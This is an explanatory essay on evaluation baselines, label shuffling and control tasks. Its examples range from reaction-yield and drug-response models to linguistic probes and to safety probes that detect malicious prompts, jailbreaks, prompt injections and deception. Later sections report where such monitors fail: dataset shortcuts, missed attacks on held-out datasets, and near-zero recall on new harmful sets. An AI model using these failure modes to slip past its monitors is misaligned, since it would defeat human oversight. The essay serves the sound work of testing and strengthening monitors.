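The model that always predicts 0 has a mean absolute error of 5 however the labels are shuffled, so p = 1 and it fails the test. A model that sometimes predicts other values is harder to judge. Using the shuffled labels as predictions gives an average mean absolute error of 9.5 and an average r² of −1, so a model can do much better than that and still do worse than one that always predicts the same value.

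Models that predict the yield of a chemical reaction show the same problem. Probst (2025), in *Commit*, compared several on 781 Buchwald–Hartwig reactions from laboratory notebooks. These reactions use palladium to join an amine to an aromatic ring. More than 450 million combinations of ingredients are possible, so the data cover very few of them.

| Model | r² | Mean absolute error |
|---|---|---|
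| Shuffled yields | −0.16 | 0.25 |
| Yield-BERT, a language model for reactions | −0.01 | 0.25 |
| YieldGNN, a network that uses molecular graphs | 0.05 | 0.23 |
| Random forest on a simple reaction fingerprint | 0.24 | 0.20 |

Shuffling did reveal the weak models here. Probst concluded that Yield-BERT and YieldGNN are not much better than the shuffled baseline, and that even the best models are of limited use in a laboratory.

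Comparing Yield-BERT's r² with the shuffled baseline's makes the model look better than it is. Yield-BERT scores 0.15 higher, but it does no better than always predicting the average yield, which would give an r² of about 0. The shuffled baseline scores below that because a model that fits noise makes worse predictions than the average does.

Skewed yields can also make the mean absolute error look good. *What can reaction databases teach us about Buchwald–Hartwig cross-couplings?* found that yields in reaction databases lean towards high values, both in patents and other publications. Guessing the same high yield every time will be fairly close for many of these reactions.

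### A tree that beats chance and loses to a constant

Lipiński and Szurmak found the accuracy problem in their Case IV, a classifier for molecules that bind to the glucocorticoid receptor, the protein through which cortisol acts. Their training set had 100 binders and 3,600 decoys, molecules presumed not to bind. They chose this ratio to imitate a real drug search, in which binders are rare. The model was a decision tree that applies at most three tests to a molecule's descriptors.

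| | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real tree | 0.94 | 0.28 | 0.90 | 0.43 |
| Trees trained on random descriptors (mean of 25) | 0.50 | 0.04 | 0.81 | 0.08 |
| "Nothing binds" | 0.97 | undefined | 0 | undefined |
| "Everything binds" | 0.03 | 0.03 | 1 | 0.05 |

(Lipiński and Szurmak give 0.06 for the last F1, probably because they rounded the precision to 0.03 before calculating it.)

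The tree's accuracy is four standard deviations above the mean for random descriptors, but lower than the accuracy of always answering "nothing binds". The tree also did worse than this constant answer on a test set of 50 other binders and 1,800 decoys, where its accuracy was 0.93 and the constant answer's was again 0.97.

The random-descriptor trees have low accuracy because they flag about half of the molecules. An ordinary tree trained on these data would call almost everything a non-binder and reach about 0.97, even with random descriptors. The training procedure therefore probably gave binders extra weight, which is common when one class is rare. Lipiński and Szurmak didn't shuffle the labels in this case, but the trees would probably have flagged about half of the molecules again, so the shuffled accuracy would also have been near 0.50. Label shuffling would therefore not have revealed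 the inflation. Comparing the score with that of the constant answer does reveal it, and they included that comparison.

They judged the tree mainly by precision and F1, and it is clearly good by those measures. It finds 90% of the binders, and 28% of the molecules it flags are binders, compared with 2.7% of the whole set. Its balanced accuracy is 0.92, versus 0.50 for both constant answers and about 0.65 for the random-descriptor trees on their training data.

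Probes are often trained with the classes weighted equally. If a researcher does this and then reports plain accuracy, the scores on shuffled labels will be near 0.50 at any base rate, and the real score will look far more impressive than it is.

### Predicting what is popular

With more than two classes, the constant answer is the most common class. Beker, Roszak and colleagues (2022), in *Machine Learning May Sometimes Simply Capture Literature Popularity Trends*, tried to predict the conditions that chemists use for Suzuki coupling, a reaction that joins two ring-shaped fragments with the help of palladium. They had 16,748 published reactions with a known catalyst, base and solvent. Their baseline ignored the molecules and always named the most popular conditions. These are the shares of reactions for which the first guess, or one of the first three, was right:

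| | Popularity baseline | Neural networks |
|---|---|---|
| Base, 7 classes, first guess | 76.8% | 74.8–80.6% |
| Solvent, 6 classes, first guess | 29.8% | 42.2–51.7% |
| Solvent, 6 classes, first three guesses | 75.5% | 76.9–81.2% |
| Solvent, 13 classes, first guess | 29.7% | 36.0–43.3% |

Beker and colleagues conclude that none of the models did significantly better than naming popular conditions. That is fair for bases, where an accuracy of 80.6% is less than four percentage points above the accuracy of always naming carbonates. It is too strong for solvents, where, with six classes, even the weakest network's first guess was right 12 percentage points more often than the baseline. These networks evidently learned something, although an accuracy of around 50% isn't much help to a chemist.

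Label shuffling would probably have shown that skewed labels inflated the accuracy for bases. A network trained on shuffled bases, with no extra weight for rare classes, would learn to predict carbonates nearly every time and score about 77%. But the popularity baseline gives the same information without any training. A p-value would add little, because with so many reactions even a tiny gain would be statistically significant.

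The labels have another weakness that neither test can detect. They record the conditions that chemists chose and published, and a chemist may have chosen a solvent because it was on the shelf. A model could predict such choices well without being able to predict which conditions work best.

### How much of a correlation comes from differences between drugs?

In the examples so far, the strong baseline was a single constant, but when the data come in groups with very different averages, it is the average of each group. For example, some cancer drugs kill cells at far lower concentrations than others, whatever the type of cancer. A model that predicts drug response and has learned only each drug's usual strength will have a high correlation over the whole dataset, but it can't help a doctor predict which patients will respond to a given drug.

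Suppose two drugs are tested on three cell lines (laboratory populations of cancer cells), and the true values are 1, 2 and 3 for one drug and 11, 12 and 13 for the other. A model predicts 3, 2 and 1 for the first drug and 13, 12 and 11 for the second. It ranks the cell lines in reverse order for both drugs, so the correlation within each drug is −1, but the correlation over all six values is 0.95.

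Bernett, Iversen and colleagues (2026), in *Critical evaluation of drug response prediction models with DrEval*, measured this effect on a dataset of 886 cell lines and 545 compounds. The models predicted the logarithm of the concentration at which a drug has half its effect. The researchers first held out random pairs of drug and cell line and tested predictors that use only averages from the training data:

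| Prediction | r² |
|---|---|
| Overall average | 0.000 |
| Average for the tissue | 0.025 |
| Average for the cell line | 0.060 |
| Average for the drug | 0.675 |
| Drug and cell line averages combined | 0.736 |

An r² of 0.736 corresponds to a correlation of about 0.86. The most elaborate model, a deep neural network, reached 0.91, so averages alone could produce most of its pooled correlation. Its correlation fell to 0.56 when Bernett and colleagues calculated it separately for each drug.

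They also predicted each value from drug and cell line averages, subtracted that baseline from both the true values and the models' predictions, and calculated r² on what was left. For cell lines absent from the training data, r² was 0.11 for the neural network and 0.19 for a random forest. About half of the models they tested were not significantly better than the averages.

Heo (2026), in *Training distribution determines the ceiling of drug-blind cancer sensitivity prediction*, gives an approximate formula for the pooled correlation:

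r(pooled) ≈ a × r(between drugs) + b × r(within drugs)

The first correlation compares the drugs' true and predicted averages, and the second compares deviations from those averages. The weights a and b depend on how much of the variation in the true and predicted values lies between drugs and how much within them. If 70% of both lies between drugs, then a is 0.7 and b is 0.3. A model with a correlation of 0.95 between drugs and 0.30 within them would have a pooled correlation of about 0.76. Doubling the correlation within drugs to 0.60, the part that matters for choosing patients, would raise the pooled correlation only to about 0.85.

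The split of 70 to 30 is realistic. In Heo's data, predicting each drug's true average for every cell line gives a pooled correlation of 0.837. Squaring that gives 0.70, the share of the variation that lies between drugs. Published models for drugs absent from the training data reach only about 0.51. The comparison is unfair to those models because nobody knows a new drug's true average, but it shows that drug averages alone can produce a high pooled correlation. When Heo gave a model each drug's mechanism of action as an extra input, the pooled correlation rose by 0.041 and the average correlation within drugs didn't change.

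As in the earlier example of a probe that reads only the source, shuffling the responses over the whole dataset would not have exposed this problem, but shuffling them within each drug would. The drug-average baseline shows the same problem without any shuffling, and reporting the correlation within each drug removes it from the score.

### Malicious prompts from 17 datasets

Probes that detect malicious prompts have the same problem, except that the labels are skewed by dataset instead of by drug. Researchers often build a benchmark by pooling public datasets, and many of these contain only attacks or only harmless text, so any feature that identifies one of these datasets also predicts the label.

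In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) pooled 18 datasets with 105,034 prompts, 47% of them malicious. The malicious prompts included requests for harmful information, jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safety training) and prompt injections (instructions hidden in material, such as emails, that an AI agent will read). Fomin merged two very similar datasets, leaving 17 for the main tests. Of these, six were wholly malicious, five wholly benign and six mixed.

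Based on the sizes and label shares of these datasets, a classifier given only the dataset each prompt came from, and using that dataset's share of malicious prompts as its score, would have an accuracy of 0.90 and an AUROC of 0.97. The AUROC is so high because in about 98% of pairs of one malicious and one benign prompt, the two prompts come from different datasets. Activations do reveal the dataset, since a linear classifier that Fomin trained on them identified it correctly 89% of the time.

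Fomin then compared ordinary five-fold cross-validation with a leave-one-dataset-out test. This test trains the probe on all the datasets but one, scores it on the one left out, and repeats the process until each dataset has had its turn. These are the AUROCs over all the prompts:

| Model | Cross-validation | Leave-one-dataset-out |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.996 | 0.912 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.999 | 0.920 |
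| Qwen-3.5-4B | 0.998 | 0.845 |
| Qwen-3.5-2B | 0.998 | 0.829 |

Fomin puts the gap at 8.0 to 16.5 percentage points, although the two scores for the smallest model differ by 16.9. Using separate test sets didn't help when they came from the same sources as the training data, and the score for Llama was 0.997. Every prompt from Mosscap, one of these sources, is an attempt to extract a password, and Fomin presented them all with the same system prompt. The probe classified 99.5% of Mosscap's test prompts correctly when the training data included other Mosscap prompts, and 79.4% when it didn't.

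Results for individual datasets were also hard to predict. The attacks in one dataset are instructions hidden in the output of software tools. The Llama probe caught 98.9% of them without having trained on that dataset, while the probe for the smallest Qwen model caught none.

Wholly malicious and wholly benign datasets cause only part of the gap. When Fomin excluded them, along with a mixed dataset that was 95% malicious, average accuracy on the remaining five was still 12.5 points lower in the leave-one-dataset-out test than in cross-validation.

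But part of the gap in AUROC may arise because the test pools scores from 17 different probes, and a score of 0.6 from one may mean something different from 0.6 from another. If the probe tested on one benign dataset generally gives higher scores than the others, AUROC falls even if every probe ranks prompts well. This matters much less in cross-validation, where the five probes have nearly the same training data.

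Shuffling the labels within each dataset would have exposed the problem, which shuffling them over all the prompts would have missed. After a within-dataset shuffle, a refitted probe could still learn to recognise the datasets and reach an AUROC as high as 0.97. Scoring a classifier that uses only the dataset's identity is a more direct check and takes a few lines of arithmetic. Neither check measures how the probe will do on a new dataset, so the leave-one-dataset-out test is still necessary.

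### Do shortcuts cause the gap?

The probes may rely on shortcuts that identify the dataset. Fomin looked for such shortcuts with a sparse autoencoder, a network that translates activations into a much larger set of features, most of which are zero for any given text. These features are often easier to interpret than single activations. Fomin left each dataset out of the probe's training in turn and measured the fraction of each feature's weight that remained. The lowest fraction is the feature's retention. If a feature's weight fell from 2.0 to 0.6 without one dataset, and fell less without any other, its retention would be 0.3.

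Of the 50 features with the largest weights for Llama, 14 had a retention below 0.5, and Fomin classed them as shortcuts. But removing all 14 changed the AUROC by only 0.1 percentage points, because other features made up for them. Fomin therefore doesn't claim that shortcuts cause the gap.

Another experiment removed the 16 directions in the activations that best identified the dataset. The probe's accuracy in the leave-one-dataset-out test fell by 1.75 points, while removing 16 random directions made almost no difference. Accuracy should have risen if the dataset directions had only interfered with detecting attacks. The effect of removing them ranged from a gain of 21 points on one dataset to a loss of 34 on another. Fomin thinks the directions that identify datasets partly overlap with those that identify attacks, so removing one set damages the other. None of the seven standard remedies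 Fomin tried closed the gap, and the best raised accuracy by 0.7 points.

A simpler explanation for much of the gap may be that the datasets contain different kinds of attack, so leaving one out can remove the only training examples of its kind. Two datasets consist of plain harmful requests. The probe got 71.1% of these right when only one of the two was missing from training, and 44.6% when both were missing. A probe could lose this much accuracy without having used any shortcut. The leave-one-dataset-out test measures how well a probe performs on a new dataset, but it can't show whether a drop in accuracy comes from a lost shortcut or a new kind of attack.

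### A shared pool of benign prompts

AUROC can't be computed on a held-out dataset that is wholly malicious, because it compares positives with negatives and the dataset has no negatives. The researcher can instead report the share of prompts the probe classifies correctly at a fixed threshold, but a probe that flags everything would get 100%, as would, on a wholly benign dataset, a probe that flags nothing.

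David and Fomin (2026), in *Prompted to Discriminate*, solve this by ranking each dataset's malicious prompts against the same fixed pool of benign prompts, drawn from four datasets of ordinary questions and instructions. Nine of their 13 datasets contain malicious prompts, but only four of those nine also contain benign ones, so an AUROC within the dataset exists for only four. The shared pool gives all nine an AUROC, with a probe that flags everything getting 0.5. Differences between the nine scores can't come from some datasets having easier benign prompts.

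For Llama-3.1-8B, the nine AUROCs averaged 0.90 but ranged from 0.98 for one set of plain harmful requests to 0.80 for a set of prompt injections. The AUROC for Mosscap was 0.83, and the probe caught only 4.9% of its attacks at a threshold that flagged 1% of the benign pool. A single pooled score would not have shown these failures.

Source and label are still linked in the shared pool. The benign prompts are mostly ordinary chat, while many of the attacks have an unusual format, so a probe that only detects unusual formatting could still rank attacks above benign prompts. The leave-one-dataset-out test prevents the probe from learning the format of the dataset it is tested on, but the probe can still learn a format that several attack datasets share. A researcher can measure how well length and formatting separate the two classes by training a classifier on those features alone and scoring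 it against the same pool. A better pool would also include benign prompts in the same format as the attacks, such as ordinary emails alongside emails that carry hidden instructions.

The scores also depend on how the probes were trained. As in Fomin's benchmark, each prompt is scored by a probe that didn't train on its dataset, so different probes often score the malicious and benign prompts. David and Fomin therefore rely on differences between methods rather than on the AUROCs themselves. They used the pool to test whether the probe is more accurate when a short instruction after the user's message asks the model to classify that message. The best such instruction raised the average AUROC for Llama by 3.8 points. Computing AUROC within each dataset would have covered fewer than half of the datasets with attacks, and David and Fomin found that it made one instruction that didn't ask for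 classification look more helpful than it was.

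## What does scrambling the inputs show that scrambling the labels cannot?

In Fomin's benchmark of malicious prompts, a classifier given only the name of the dataset each prompt came from would reach an AUROC of 0.97. In 2018, two groups of researchers argued over whether a model that predicted chemical reactions had learned chemistry or was only recognising the ingredients. Shuffling the labels could not have settled this, because both sides agreed that the inputs predicted the labels but disagreed about which information in the inputs predicted them.

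### Random numbers that predict reaction yields

In *Predicting reaction performance in C–N cross-coupling using machine learning*, Ahneman, Estrada and colleagues (2018) used a robotic system to run 4,608 Buchwald–Hartwig reactions, including controls. They tried every combination of 15 halides (the molecules to be joined to an amine), 4 ligands, 3 bases and 23 additives that might interfere with the reaction. They described each reaction with 120 numbers, such as atomic charges and vibration frequencies. They then trained a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees, on 70% of the reactions. It predicted the yields of the other 30% with an r² of 0.92. In a harder test, on eight additives absent from the training data, r² was 0.83.

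Kangway Chuang and Michael Keiser, at the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF), replaced the descriptors with random numbers and trained the same kind of model. According to UCSF's *Training computers to think more like scientists* (2019), the new model made nearly the same predictions. Their *Comment on “Predicting reaction performance in C–N cross-coupling using machine learning”* (2018) concluded that the experimental design couldn't distinguish a model trained on chemistry from one trained on random numbers.

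Random numbers can work because each reagent keeps the same ones in every reaction, so they identify it. Suppose halide A has the code 0.35, halide B has 0.66, additive X has 0.81 and additive Y has 0.24. The training data contain three reactions:

- A with X yields 70%.
- A with Y yields 40%.
- B with X yields 50%.

Replacing X with Y lowers the yield by 30 points and replacing A with B lowers it by 20, so a model that adds up these effects predicts 20% for B with Y, without any data on that combination or any information about chemistry. In the real dataset, each additive took part in 180 reactions. A random 70% of the data therefore included about 126 reactions with each additive, plenty to learn its usual effect.

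Shuffling the yields would not have exposed this. The model with random codes does far better on real yields than on shuffled ones, so it would pass a permutation test as easily as the chemical model. Drawing new random numbers for every reaction would not have exposed it either, because the numbers would no longer identify the reagents. The control works only because it removes the chemical information while keeping a fixed code for each reagent.

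### Who was right?

Estrada, Ahneman and colleagues (2018) replied in *Response to Comment on “Predicting reaction performance in C–N cross-coupling using machine learning”* that the chemical model significantly outperformed the random ones on reagents absent from training. The two kinds of model should differ there, because a random code carries no information about how a new reagent behaves. If a new additive Z gets the code 0.55, a decision tree that separates X from Y at 0.525 would treat Z like X by accident. A real chemical similarity between Z and X might be a good reason to treat them alike.

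But even when a test uses new additives, the model has already seen the other three ingredients. It can predict a good part of the yield from the halide, ligand and base, as if the new additive had an average effect. An r² of 0.83 is therefore hard to judge without a baseline. Estrada told Chemistry World that the test set should include reagents with extreme outcomes, because those are the ones random models can't predict.

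The same Princeton laboratory later ran a stricter comparison and credited its exchange with Chuang and Keiser for the change. In *Predicting Reaction Yields via Supervised Learning*, Żurański, Martinez Alvarado and colleagues (2021) left out one additive at a time and compared each model with two baselines: a random forest given random codes, and the average yield of training reactions that shared the remaining ingredients. The random forest given chemical features was significantly better than both, but it improved on random codes by only 2–6%. Żurański and colleagues say that a gain of this size doesn't make the model more useful for prediction.

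On a second dataset, of 740 reactions that replace an alcohol group with fluorine, none of the nine models was clearly better than the others when the test alcohol was new. Chuang and Keiser were therefore right that the original random split couldn't show whether the descriptors mattered, and Estrada and colleagues were right that the descriptors mattered for new additives, though only slightly.

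Żurański and colleagues also replaced the descriptors with random numbers, one type of ingredient at a time. Only replacing the additives' descriptors made a significant difference. The halides, ligands and bases were all in the training data, so random numbers that identified each one were enough. Replacing a single additive descriptor had little effect, because the others carried much of the same information. Similarly, when Fomin removed 14 suspected shortcuts from a probe, its AUROC changed by only 0.1 points.

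### Adversarial controls

Chuang and Keiser generalised the lesson in *Adversarial Controls for Scientific Machine Learning* (2018). They warn that learning algorithms readily exploit confounding variables and experimental artifacts, and call for experiments that check whether a model's performance has a meaningful cause. These experiments are based on laboratory controls, in which a scientist repeats an experiment without the ingredient that is supposed to make it work.

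Other researchers also use the term "adversarial controls" for label shuffling. *Machine learning-driven multifunctional peptide engineering for sustained ocular drug delivery*, a study of drugs for the eye, uses it for models trained on shuffled responses. That control rules out luck, but not the possibility that a model merely detects which ingredients are present. A control can rule out only the explanation it was built to imitate, so the researcher has to think of that explanation first.

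Researchers can also swap inputs instead of destroying them. *MolP2SBench* (Xie, Shi and colleagues, 2026) gave language models a molecule with a missing piece, physical measurements of the whole molecule and two to four candidates for the piece. One check shuffled the measurements between tasks to see whether accuracy fell. The other replaced them with the measurements of another candidate to see whether the answer changed to match. The two checks could rank kinds of data differently. GPT-5.6 Sol gained more accuracy from one form of hydrogen NMR data than from carbon NMR peaks, but it was less likely to follow the hydrogen data when they pointed to another candidate. A fall in accuracy after shuffling shows that the input helps, but not how closely the predictions follow it.

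### Control tasks for language models

Like reagents in the yield data, words recur in text, and a probe can recognise them. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured how well a probe can do just by memorising words. They trained probes on vectors from ELMo, an early language model that produces a vector for each word in its context. The probes had to assign each word one of 45 part-of-speech tags, such as singular noun or plural noun.

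The control task gives every word in the vocabulary one random tag, drawn according to how common the tags are. If "dog" gets the tag for a past-tense verb, it keeps that tag wherever it occurs. ELMo can't have learned these tags, since they didn't exist when it was trained. A probe can learn them only by identifying the word and memorising its tag. Selectivity is the accuracy on the real tags minus the accuracy on the random ones. These are the results for ELMo's first contextual layer, in percent:

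| Probe | Real tags | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Neural network, one hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| Neural network, one hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The large network is only 0.1 points better than the linear probe on the real tags, but 21.6 points better at memorising random ones. Shrinking its hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 barely reduced its accuracy on the real tags and made it much more selective. Dropout, a common method that switches off random units during training, didn't reliably help.

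The large network's selectivity was even lower when the task was to find which other word each word depends on grammatically. The control version randomly assigned each word one of three targets, which it kept in every sentence: itself, the first word or the last word. The large network scored 92.3% on the real task and 93.0% on the control, so its selectivity was negative.

### Why a probe can learn random labels on new text

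Probes trained on independently shuffled labels do no better than chance on held-out data, but the control-task probes got up to 93% of random tags right on sentences they hadn't seen. A control task gives every occurrence of a word the same random tag, so a probe that memorises the tag of "dog" in the training text can use it in the test text. If a researcher instead shuffles the tags of individual occurrences, "dog" may be a verb in one sentence and an adjective in the next, so memorising the first tag doesn't help with the second.

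The highest possible score is the share of test words that also occur in the training text, plus the share that are new but guessed correctly. If 5% of the test words are new and guessing the most common tag is right for 15% of those, the highest possible score is 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.15, or about 96%.

This is also why shuffling labels exposed the duplicates in the earlier example when all copies of a text shared a label, but hid them when each copy was shuffled independently. A control task uses this effect deliberately by randomising labels at a level that still lets the probe use the identity of the input, as Chuang and Keiser's codes did for reagents.

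### Should a probe be punished for memorising?

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, agree that probes need controls but object to control tasks. Real words can be ambiguous ("love" is a noun or a verb), but a control task gives each word only one tag. The ideal solution is therefore a lookup table, so choosing probes for high selectivity means choosing ones that are bad at memorising. They see no reason to penalise memorising, because memorising words is part of knowing a language.

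Their deeper objection is that a probe should measure how much information the vectors contain about the labels, and the best probe gives the best estimate, however complex. They also prove that if every sentence has its own set of vectors, the vectors contain exactly as much information about the labels as the sentence does. A perfect probe would then reveal facts about language but nothing about the model. Models differ in how easy the information is to extract, which the paper leaves for others to define.

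Pimentel and colleagues scramble the inputs instead. Their control function replaces each vector with one that depends only on the word, and they measure how much uncertainty about the word's part-of-speech tag remains. For English, the uncertainty is 3.61 bits without any vector. A vector that only identifies the word reduces it to 0.64 bits. A fastText vector, which also reflects how the word is generally used but not its context in the sentence, reduces it to 0.39 bits, and vectors from the language model BERT reduce it to 0.23 bits. Most of the information about parts of speech that a probe could extract from BERT was therefore available from the word alone. In six of the eleven languages they tested, BERT did no better than fastText.

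In *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, Voita and Titov (2020) propose measuring ease of extraction by how many bits it would take to send all the labels to someone who already has the vectors. A label takes one bit if the probe gives it a probability of 1/2, and three bits if the probability is 1/8. In one version, the sender and receiver train a probe on the first 0.1% of the labels, use it to encode the next 0.1%, retrain it on both, and continue with larger blocks. If the labels follow a simple rule, the probe becomes accurate early and the remaining labels take few bits. Arbitrary tags take many bits until the probe has seen each word.

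For ELMo's first contextual layer, a large probe got 97.5% of the real tags and 91.9% of the random ones right, a modest gap. But the real tags took 96 kilobits to send and the random ones took 515. At the layer below, which represents each word without its context, the probe was more accurate on the random tags (96.3% against 93.7%), yet they still took more kilobits to send (302 against 173). Voita and Titov also found that description length, unlike accuracy, was stable across ten probe designs, so researchers don't have to search for a selective design.

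Zhu and Rudzicz (2020), in *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes*, defend Hewitt and Liang's distinction between what the vectors contain and what the probe learns. A probe's average penalty can be written as

penalty = uncertainty in the labels − information in the vectors + the probe's shortfall

where the shortfall is the extra penalty because the probe isn't perfect. With 2 bits of uncertainty, vectors containing 1.5 bits and a shortfall of 0.3 give a penalty of 0.8. So do vectors containing 1.3 bits and a shortfall of 0.1. The penalty alone can't tell these cases apart.

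Zhu and Rudzicz also show that control tasks and control functions should give nearly equivalent results if the randomisation is perfect. Their experiments are less convincing, because the rank correlation between the two criteria over more than 10,000 probe settings was only 0.09 to 0.16, depending on the language. They describe this as high agreement because two versions of the same criterion, one using accuracy and the other the penalty, correlated just as weakly. These low correlations could equally mean that all the criteria are too noisy to choose between similar probes.

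None of these papers relies on raw accuracy alone, and much of their disagreement is about what a probe is for. A monitor has to work on new inputs, which makes it easier to judge whether memorising is a problem. Memorising common words may be harmless, since users will keep using them, but memorising the scenarios in a training set is useless if the monitor will face different ones.

### Three more checks on the inputs

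A researcher who wants to know where a probe's score comes from can also remove word order, the model's training or the activations themselves:

| Control | What it keeps | What it removes | If the control scores as well as the real probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shuffle the words of each text | The words | Order and grammar | Individual words are enough |
| Use a model with random weights | The text and the model's architecture | Everything learned in training | The probe needs little that the model learned |
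| Train a classifier on the text alone | The text | The activations | The activations add little on this dataset |

Shuffling words matters for a deception probe because the same words can describe opposite behavior. "I told them the truth and hid nothing" contains exactly the same words as "I told them nothing and hid the truth", so a probe that relies only on individual words can't distinguish them. An existing probe may fail on shuffled text only because the text produces strange activations. Training a new probe on the shuffled text is fairer, since the new probe can adapt to those activations.

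Verma, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Multilingual Language Models Encode Script Over Linguistic Structure*, used word shuffling to study individual units in a model rather than a monitor. They identified the units that respond mainly to one language, then shuffled the words within each sentence and identified the units again. For languages with distinctive scripts, such as Thai and Japanese, the overlap between the two sets was often above 0.7. (If each set has 100 units, an overlap of 0.7 means they share about 82.) When they instead wrote a language in the Latin alphabet and kept the original word order, the overlap was usually below 0.3. This low overlap makes the shuffling result easier to interpret, because it shows that the set of units can change a great deal when something they depend on is removed.

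A model with random weights still passes on information about its input. Hewitt and Liang fed ELMo's trained word vectors into layers with random weights and trained the same probes on the output. These are the results for parts of speech, in percent, with selectivity in brackets:

| Vectors | Linear probe | Large network |
|---|---|---|
| Random contextual layers | 96.3 (20.6) | 97.1 (1.6) |
| ELMo, first contextual layer | 97.2 (26.0) | 97.3 (4.5) |
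| ELMo, second contextual layer | 96.6 (31.4) | 97.0 (8.8) |

With the large network, the random layers did slightly better than ELMo's second layer. The second layer may still have learned something about parts of speech. Hewitt and Liang point to its higher selectivity, which suggests that probes rely less on word identity there. In his blog post *Designing and Interpreting Probes*, Hewitt says of a similar comparison between ELMo's two layers that selectivity only reopens the question. The random baseline does show that 97% accuracy need not reflect what ELMo learned about context.

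To check a monitor, the researcher would run the same texts through a copy of the language model with random weights and repeat the whole fitting procedure to get a new probe. If the new probe also detects "deception" with an AUROC of 0.95, the deceptive texts probably differ from the others in wording or format, which hardly requires a language model to detect. Randomising all the weights is a stronger control than Hewitt and Liang's, because it also destroys the word vectors.

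The text-only classifier takes the least compute of the three checks, because it needs no language model if it only counts words. McKenzie and colleagues' word-counting filter and Hollinsworth and colleagues' text monitors are versions of it. If counting words does as well as the probe, the dataset can't show that the activations are useful. Even if the probe does better, a stronger text classifier might match it, since the model computed the activations from text.

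### A control task for a deception probe

Hewitt and Liang's idea could be extended from words to scenarios. What follows is a sketch of such an extension, not an established method.

Suppose a dataset has 40 scenarios, such as an agent that hides a trading loss or a salesperson who describes a faulty car, with 20 conversations in each. The researcher tosses a coin for each scenario and gives all 20 conversations the resulting label. The probe trains on 15 conversations from every scenario and is tested on the other five. It can predict their labels better than chance only by identifying the scenario and applying the label it learned for that scenario. Repeating this with, say, 50 sets of coin tosses gives a stable average score. If the conversations also differ in the persona that the model plays, the researcher can do the same with one label per persona.

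Say the probe has an accuracy of 0.95 on the real labels and 0.93 on the control task, so its selectivity is only 0.02. Whether this is a problem depends on how the real labels are distributed across scenarios. If every scenario is half honest and half deceptive, remembering one label per scenario gives an accuracy of 0.50 on the real task, so remembering can't explain the 0.95. If half of the scenarios are 90% deceptive and the other half are 10% deceptive, remembering the more common label in each gives 0.90, so most of the real score could come from recognising scenarios.

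The researcher should then repeat both tasks with whole scenarios left out of training. The control accuracy should average 0.50, because the coin toss for a new scenario can't be predicted from the others. A higher average would mean that conversations from the same scenario had ended up in both the training and test sets. The accuracy on the real labels is more useful here, because it measures how well the probe does on scenarios it can't have memorised.

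The control task would be most useful for choosing between probe designs. If a linear probe and a neural network both score 0.95 on the real labels, but 0.70 and 0.93 on the control task, the linear probe is more selective and is the safer choice for a monitor that will be used on new scenarios. However, high selectivity doesn't guarantee that a probe detects deception. If deceptive answers are longer than honest ones in every scenario, a probe that detects only length will still be highly selective, because it will do well on the real labels and badly on the random ones.

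## Can a probe pass a permutation test and still read the wrong thing?

A probe can pass a permutation test by detecting any shortcut that predicts the label, as the earlier probe that detected only the source did with a global shuffle. The null hypothesis is that the labels are independent of the activations, and therefore of anything that can be calculated from them. If the length of the text can be calculated from the activations and predicts the label, the null hypothesis is false, and with enough data a probe that detects only length will get a tiny p-value.

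In *Using permutations to detect, quantify and correct for confounding*, Chaibub Neto (2018) simulated such a case. The label had no effect on the inputs, but a confounder that had a correlation of 0.6 with the label did. The classifier reached an AUROC of about 0.75, well above the 0.5 on which scores from a global shuffle centre. When Chaibub Neto shuffled labels only among examples with the same confounder value, the p-value was 0.59. In another simulation, the label did affect the inputs and the confounding was stronger. Scores from the restricted shuffle centred near 0.9, but the AUROC with unshuffled labels was about 0.98 and the p-value was below 0.0001.

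If the confounder is a quantity such as length, the researcher has to group examples by range before shuffling within each group. If the ranges are broad, some confounding remains within the groups.

*Using permutations to assess confounding in machine learning applications for digital health* also uses the centre of the restricted scores to test whether a classifier has learned the confounder. That test would wrongly flag the perfect probe in the two-source example, which ignored the source but had restricted scores centred on 0.82. *Causality-based tests to detect the influence of confounders* (2019) proves, for covariances, that such a centre is a biased estimate of the confounder's own contribution.

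### A horse detector trained without horses

In *Probing the Probes*, Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025) measured how well a probe can do with correlates alone on ResNet50, an image classifier. They trained linear probes to detect 148 kinds of object, each from 50 images with the object and 50 without. They then collected 50 images that the horse probe had wrongly classified as containing a horse, and trained a second probe to tell these false positives from ordinary images without horses. They call the second probe's weights a false-positive concept vector.

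The second kind of probe was trained without any images of the object it was supposed to detect, but it averaged 74% accuracy, compared with 81% for the standard probes. On test sets of 100 images with the object and 100 without, accuracies under shuffled labels would have a standard deviation of about 3.5 percentage points. A typical false-positive probe would therefore score almost seven standard deviations above chance.

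The two probes for an object also had similar weights, with an average cosine similarity of 0.62 (1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated). For comparison, the probes for sinks and toilets had a similarity of 0.44. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues conclude that much of the standard probes' accuracy comes from spurious correlations. For cars, these included correlations with roads and vegetation.

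The 0.62 probably overstates this. The second probe's positive examples were selected with the first probe, and both probes used the same negative examples, so some similarity was inevitable. An image of a cow may also be a false positive because cows themselves look like horses. But the 74% still shows that a probe can reach good accuracy and a tiny p-value without a single example of the target. Photographs of the same fields with and without horses would show how much a probe depends on the fields.

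### "How to make a bread"

The best-known evidence that safety probes use shortcuts comes from Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *False Sense of Security*. They trained probes on the last token's activations in Gemma, Llama and Qwen models with 4 to 72 billion parameters. Each training set combined one dataset of malicious prompts with one of benign prompts. The probes' accuracy depended heavily on the test prompts:

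| Test prompts | Correct answer | Accuracy | Type of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out prompts from the training datasets | Either | Above 98% | Either |
| Dolly, a new benign dataset | Benign | 79–95% | False alarms |
| HarmBench, a new malicious dataset | Malicious | 0–31% | Misses |
| AdvBench, a new malicious dataset | Malicious | 0–43% | Misses |
| Malicious prompts with the harm removed | Benign | 8–37% | False alarms |
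| The same harmless prompts, paraphrased | Benign | 83–100% | False alarms |
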